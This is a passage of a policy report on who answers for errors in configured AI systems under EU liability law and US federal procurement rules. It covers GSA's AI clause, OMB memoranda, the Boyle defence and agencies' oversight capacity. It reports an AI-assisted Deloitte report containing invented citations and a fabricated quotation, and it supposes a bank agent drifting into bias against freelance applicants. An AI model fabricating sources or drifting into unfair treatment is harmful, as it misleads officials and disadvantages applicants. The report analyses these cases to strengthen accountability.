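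The patient could hardly find the faulty template herself, so the Directive makes her claim easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the scribe was defective if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the scribe did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The companies can then try to prove otherwise.

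A breach of the AI Act could therefore help the patient's claim. For example, if a manufacturer skipped the risk assessment that would have covered missing allergies, she could cite that failure as grounds for presuming a defect.

The engineer's position is unclear here too. The Directive does not cover services as such, so a subcontractor that supplied only her labour would probably not be liable under it. The patient could argue that the engineer's template is a component, but a few lines of text are very different from the physical parts for which Europe first wrote these rules.

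### Do fixed roles leave responsibility scattered?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act depends on "clearly delineated roles" and that agents strain these roles. Agents also widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know, so disclosure duties do not solve the problem of many hands. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

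An agent's behaviour can also shift as its interactions accumulate, even if nobody modifies it. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift". If the bank's agent remembers past cases, it might gradually come to distrust freelance income by learning from loan officers' decisions. The result for the translator would be the same as with the engineer's line, but nobody would have made a substantial modification in the ordinary sense. The integrator would presumably remain the provider, but would learn of the problem only if its monitoring compared scores for different kinds of applicant over time.

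Blycha and colleagues see a "legal attribution gap", because the technical systems that identify agents can establish what an agent had permission to do but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent and tying it to an identified person or company. A register would show the translator whom to complain to. It would help less in finding out who asked for the new line, unless it also recorded changes to the agent's instructions.

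A large advantage of fixed roles over dividing responsibility by contribution is that a regulator knows where to start. The federal lawsuit over MiDAS in Michigan lasted almost seven years, and much of it was about who had designed what. Under the Act, a regulator can start with the company whose name is on the system and require it to produce the documentation, without first establishing who did what. Failure to produce it is itself a breach.

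Reed and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they would keep the regulated user primarily responsible while giving duties to its suppliers. The Product Liability Directive is closer to their position than the AI Act is, because it can make several companies liable for the same injury, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act replaces the old provider with a new one. A model developer or integrator with a large legal department could take advantage of Article 25 by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms, leaving a smaller customer with duties it cannot perform.

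The Commission's draft position on advertising would stop the most obvious version of this tactic, and the new fines give suppliers a reason to share what they know. Both measures work best when the parties agree on who the provider is. In the translator's case the parties disagree, and the facts that would settle the question are in messages between a bank manager and an engineer who works for neither the bank nor the integrator.

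## United States federal purchasing rules: what a contractor's engineer may do and who answers for it

The EU's AI Act defines no role for an engineer who configures a customer's system, but US federal purchasing rules, which long predate generative AI, limit what such an engineer may do in a government office. The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, so a federal agency that buys AI relies mainly on these purchasing rules, White House instructions to agencies, and the contract itself. State agencies, such as Michigan's, follow their own purchasing laws.

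### Limits on a contractor's staff

Only federal employees may perform "inherently governmental functions", which a 1998 statute defines as those "so intimately related to the public interest" that they require a federal employee. These functions include setting agency policy, awarding contracts and directing federal staff. Under 2011 guidance from the White House's procurement office, a contractor may still make choices if agency policy already limits the acceptable options and an official can override the result. The guidance also warns that a contractor can pre-empt an official's decision by handing over work so nearly final that approval is a formality.

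Agencies also may not use a contract to hire people who are in effect employees, unless a statute specifically allows it. The main sign of such a "personal services" contract is that government staff supervise the contractor's people more or less continuously. Other signs are that those people work in the agency's offices, use its equipment and stay for more than a year. Many forward-deployed engineers fit much of this description.

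These two limits are awkward to combine. The agency has to control the decisions that result from the engineer's work, but it should not direct her day to day. In principle, an official writes down what the system must do, the engineer's employer tells her how to do it, and the official accepts or rejects the result. That suits software delivered every few months better than a system prompt that the engineer may change at short notice because a manager complained.

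An organisational conflict of interest arises when a company's other business could bias its work for the government. Typically, the contractor writes the requirements for a purchase it could then win, evaluates its own products, or learns things that give it an unfair advantage over competitors. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign and change the contract, must prevent or reduce a significant conflict, or obtain a formal waiver.

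Suppose a model developer lends an engineer to a federal agency that pays disability benefits. The limits would apply to three of her tasks roughly as follows:

| Task | What she may do | Where she would probably go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the score at which software holds a payment for a fraud check | Measure the effect of each setting, recommend one, and enter the number an official chooses | Choosing the number herself when agency policy gives no range |
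| Writing instructions for an assistant that answers applicants | Turn the agency's written policy into instructions and test them | Filling a gap in the policy, such as which documents to accept as proof |
| Advising on buying more of her employer's product | Explain what it does and costs, as a salesperson would | Writing the requirements for the purchase or comparing the bids |

The law reserves the choice of the number in the first row for an official, even though it may look technical. Suppose that lowering it from 80 to 70 holds 12,000 more payments a month and catches 200 more frauds. Then 11,800 people who did nothing wrong wait for their money, 59 for each extra fraud, and the official has to decide whether catching those frauds is worth the delay.

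The official may not know enough to disagree with the contractor's engineer, a problem Judge Lawson noted in the Michigan case. The engineer's recommendation could then determine the decision even though the official signed it, which is the danger the 2011 guidance describes.

All three limits appear in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the Trump administration is rewriting. Agencies have been adopting the new text as temporary deviations from the old, and the Department of Commerce (2025) issued one memorandum covering the regulation up to part 53. Formal rule-making has also begun, and Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* lists acquisition planning among the first subjects. The wording of the limits may therefore change, but regulators cannot rewrite the 1998 statute.

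### The White House's instructions to agencies

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems, so they would not have governed Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

M-25-21 has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding applications for federal benefits, assessing the risk that individuals pose in law enforcement, and diagnosing patients. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. The fraud score would almost certainly count as high-impact. An applicant who gives up because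 the assistant gave a wrong answer is as badly off as one whom the agency rejects, although an agency might argue that its assistant only answers questions.

An agency must meet seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before using it, in conditions that resemble real use
- assess its likely impact in writing
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
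- keep a person able to oversee it and intervene
- give people affected by it a way to appeal
- consult users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. After that, they must stop using a noncompliant system unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver, for example because compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations.

The impact assessment must also include a review by someone in the agency who did not develop the system, and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. A vendor's engineer can supply most of the evidence but cannot sign. The signature is less useful once the system changes, because an official who accepted the risk in March may never see an instruction the engineer adds in June. OMB expects agencies to keep the assessment up to date, but one new line in a prompt may not seem like a reason to reopen it.

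M-25-22 applies to purchases that agencies began from about October 2025. It directs agencies to write contracts that let them test and monitor the AI throughout its use and that require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. To make changing vendors easier, agencies should secure the right to move their data and models elsewhere and have the vendor pass on its knowledge, which matters most where an embedded engineer built the system.

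OMB's later changes mostly concern political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which require truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In December OMB published guidance on writing this requirement into contracts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting duties as covering transparency, documentation and disclosure.

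### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the whole federal government can buy from. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause on AI for them, and changed it twice before adopting it:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI of every kind | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
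| Upstream suppliers | The prime contractor is responsible for every "service provider" | Duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | The prime contractor is responsible; duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Any known failure by a supplier to follow the clause | Material violations of the clause |
| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
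| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | 25% of the order |

GSA issued the final version as a deviation in late September. It took effect on 19 October and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but do not have to.

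The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, is responsible for complying with the clause even when someone else trained the model. It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. To prove compliance, it can rely on subcontract terms, written statements from the subcontractors and records of its own checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. In a dispute between the government and the prime contractor, the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms. The prime contractor may still be unable to recover much from the model's developer, whose standard terms usually cap its liability.

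In June, GSA had defined an integrator as a company that selects, configures and adapts a model for a particular use, including through system prompts and guardrails. This definition was the closest the federal rules came to describing what a forward-deployed engineer does. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) advised integrators to document their configuration decisions. GSA dropped the definition, along with those of the other three roles, after suppliers objected. BSA, a software industry group, said that service providers would probably be unable to comply, and PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers that publish their models' weights.

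The final clause follows the principle in Nvidia's comment that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This suits the clause's main purpose, protecting data, but works less well for bad answers, because a developer can supply a flawed model without ever touching the customer's data. Anthropic supplied its model on the Pentagon's networks without touching the data there. Under GSA's clause, an equivalent supplier would not seem to be a subcontractor, so the prime contractor would answer for faults that only the developer could repair.

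An engineer who writes prompts but never opens a case file might also fall outside the definition. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted system prompts written for the government as government data. If officials read the final version of the clause the same way, her employer is covered. Either way, the prime contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical means when compliance depends on how someone configures the model.

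If an error like the one that affected the man without a payslip happened at a federal agency, it would probably go unreported despite the reporting duties. It would not be a security incident, because no data would have leaked, and it would not be clear that anyone had violated the clause. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes answers markedly less truthful or weakens safety limits. The engineer's shorter instruction would qualify, but in GSA's drafts the seven-day period began when the contractor identified the problem, which it might never do.

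Privacy rules can make such an error harder to trace. The June draft required "eyes off" handling, under which the contractor's staff could not view government data and audit logs could not contain it. An engineer investigating a complaint would have known when the assistant answered but not what it said. The final clause lets support and maintenance firms see data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, which should allow an investigation if the agency agrees that one is necessary. The agency can also keep its own copy of the conversations.

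GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that an official could still try to pressure a vendor, but that the final version gave less opportunity for this than the drafts. An official who succeeded would influence the model's answers without appearing in any record of its configuration.

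### When the government approved the design

A contractor that injures somebody may be able to avoid liability because the government chose the design. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and so would not open against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

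1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that designing military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and performance that the government is entitled to make. It also reasoned that if juries could hold suppliers liable for those choices, suppliers would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether the defence also covers civilian products.

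A hatch has a drawing, which the government either approved or did not. The contract for a benefits assistant is more likely to require "accurate and helpful answers", which is a goal rather than a precise specification. If the engineer edits the assistant's instructions three times a week, it will go through about 150 versions in a year. If version 97 gave a harmful answer, a court would have to ask whether the government had approved that version. Courts generally expect officials to have considered the feature in dispute, so approving an update without reading it would probably not be enough.

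The second condition is also difficult to meet because a language model, unlike a hatch built to the drawing, can follow an approved instruction one day and misapply it the next. The third could defeat the defence. An engineer who has watched the same model fail at other customers knows about dangers that the agency does not, and her employer would have to show that she told the agency about them.

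If Michigan's MiDAS system had been a federal project, it would have fitted the first two conditions much better, because the agency wrote the logic trees and FAST coded them. The defence therefore favours suppliers of fixed rules. A vendor of adaptable AI that wants this protection should get an official to approve each important change and put its own warnings in writing. An investigator would also need the records of those approvals and warnings to find out who caused an error.

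Under a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to help write software must record which models and versions they used, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for safety or security. The instruction holds developers "fully accountable" for such code, as quoted in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). It adds that using AI does not absolve "the developer or the government", which leaves open how the two would share the blame.

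The government may owe nothing for bad advice. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He received an out-of-date answer, earned too much and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice from an official cannot entitle anyone to money that a statute does not allow. The law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation and does not cover independent contractors. An applicant misled by an AI assistant might therefore have no claim against the agency and only a difficult one against the vendor.

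### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte returned part of its fee after AI introduced errors into its work. The employment department had paid it about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited research that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

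In the corrected version, published in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model running in the department's own Microsoft cloud account. The original had not mentioned this. Deloitte repaid its final instalment, a little under A$100,000, and the department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. The department hosted the model, so it was probably well placed to know that Deloitte was using it, but its staff still published the report with the errors.

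Officials later spoke of stricter terms on AI in future consultancy contracts. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that require a supplier to get approval before using AI in its work and to keep records of that use. With such clauses, the department would have known to review the work more carefully, but someone would still have had to check the footnotes.

GSA's final clause would not necessarily require the same disclosure in the United States. It leaves out AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the contractor delivers the tool, the government has access to it, or the contracting officer decides otherwise. An American agency that buys a report written with the consultancy's own AI tools therefore needs to ask for disclosure separately. The March draft would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, all the AI they used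 on it.

Rudge could find the errors because the report was public and anyone could look up its references. Nobody outside an agency can read the instructions given to its benefits assistant, and an applicant who gets a wrong answer has nothing to compare it with. An agency that relies on outsiders to catch its contractors' mistakes will therefore learn of far fewer in a configured system than in a report.

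### Whether agencies can supervise the work

A contracting officer usually appoints a representative to check a contractor's work from day to day. Suppose the representative has ten hours a week for the benefits assistant and the engineer makes 15 changes a week. The representative then has 40 minutes to read each change, test it and consider which applicants it might harm, if she does nothing else on the contract. She also needs to understand prompts well enough to spot a problem. The escorts who watched Microsoft's foreign engineers had plenty of time but could not judge the engineers' commands.

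To supervise a contractor's engineers, an agency needs skilled staff and a complete record of its AI systems. Federal auditors have found weaknesses in both. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce, and so could not say how many AI workers it had or needed. In the same month, GAO found that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories of their AI.

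The workload has grown quickly since then. In July 2025 GAO reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and that officials were struggling to get enough technical resources and money. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that its health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of the AI chat tools its clinicians used. The officials who approved the tools had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre.

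These audits are indirect evidence because they did not examine how agencies supervise vendors' engineers. The oldest also predate the current rules. Still, an agency that cannot list its AI systems or track their risks probably does not review a contractor's prompts every week.

The government has also lost some of the people who could do it. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, an in-house technology team that built software for agencies and helped them judge vendors' work. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began recruiting a "War Force" of young technologists in June 2026. Recruits will serve two years, which is long enough to learn how a system works but may be too short to see the consequences of a bad setting.

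Purchasing staff have had to learn the new rules at the same time. In a July memorandum, GSA (2026) told them to ask GSAi, its AI assistant, about the rewritten regulation before emailing its policy experts. It also encouraged staff and the public to use AI to compare the old and new texts, since it did not plan to publish a marked-up version. Using AI in these ways is probably quick and usually adequate, but if a contracting officer gets a wrong answer about her duty to supervise an AI vendor, there may be nobody nearby who would notice.

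Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that vendors cannot fill the gap, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. It proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, and that Congress give GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security. Logs would help auditors reconstruct an error after a complaint, but would not stop an engineer from choosing a bad threshold.

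The 2011 guidance puts that duty on the agency, which must keep enough capable staff of its own to control its contractors. If no official can evaluate the engineer's choice of 70 over 80, an official's approval does not make the choice the government's, and the contractor may be performing an inherently governmental function even if the paperwork is in order. The agency is then supposed to strengthen its oversight or give the work to federal employees, but both require the kind of staff it lacked when it hired the contractor.
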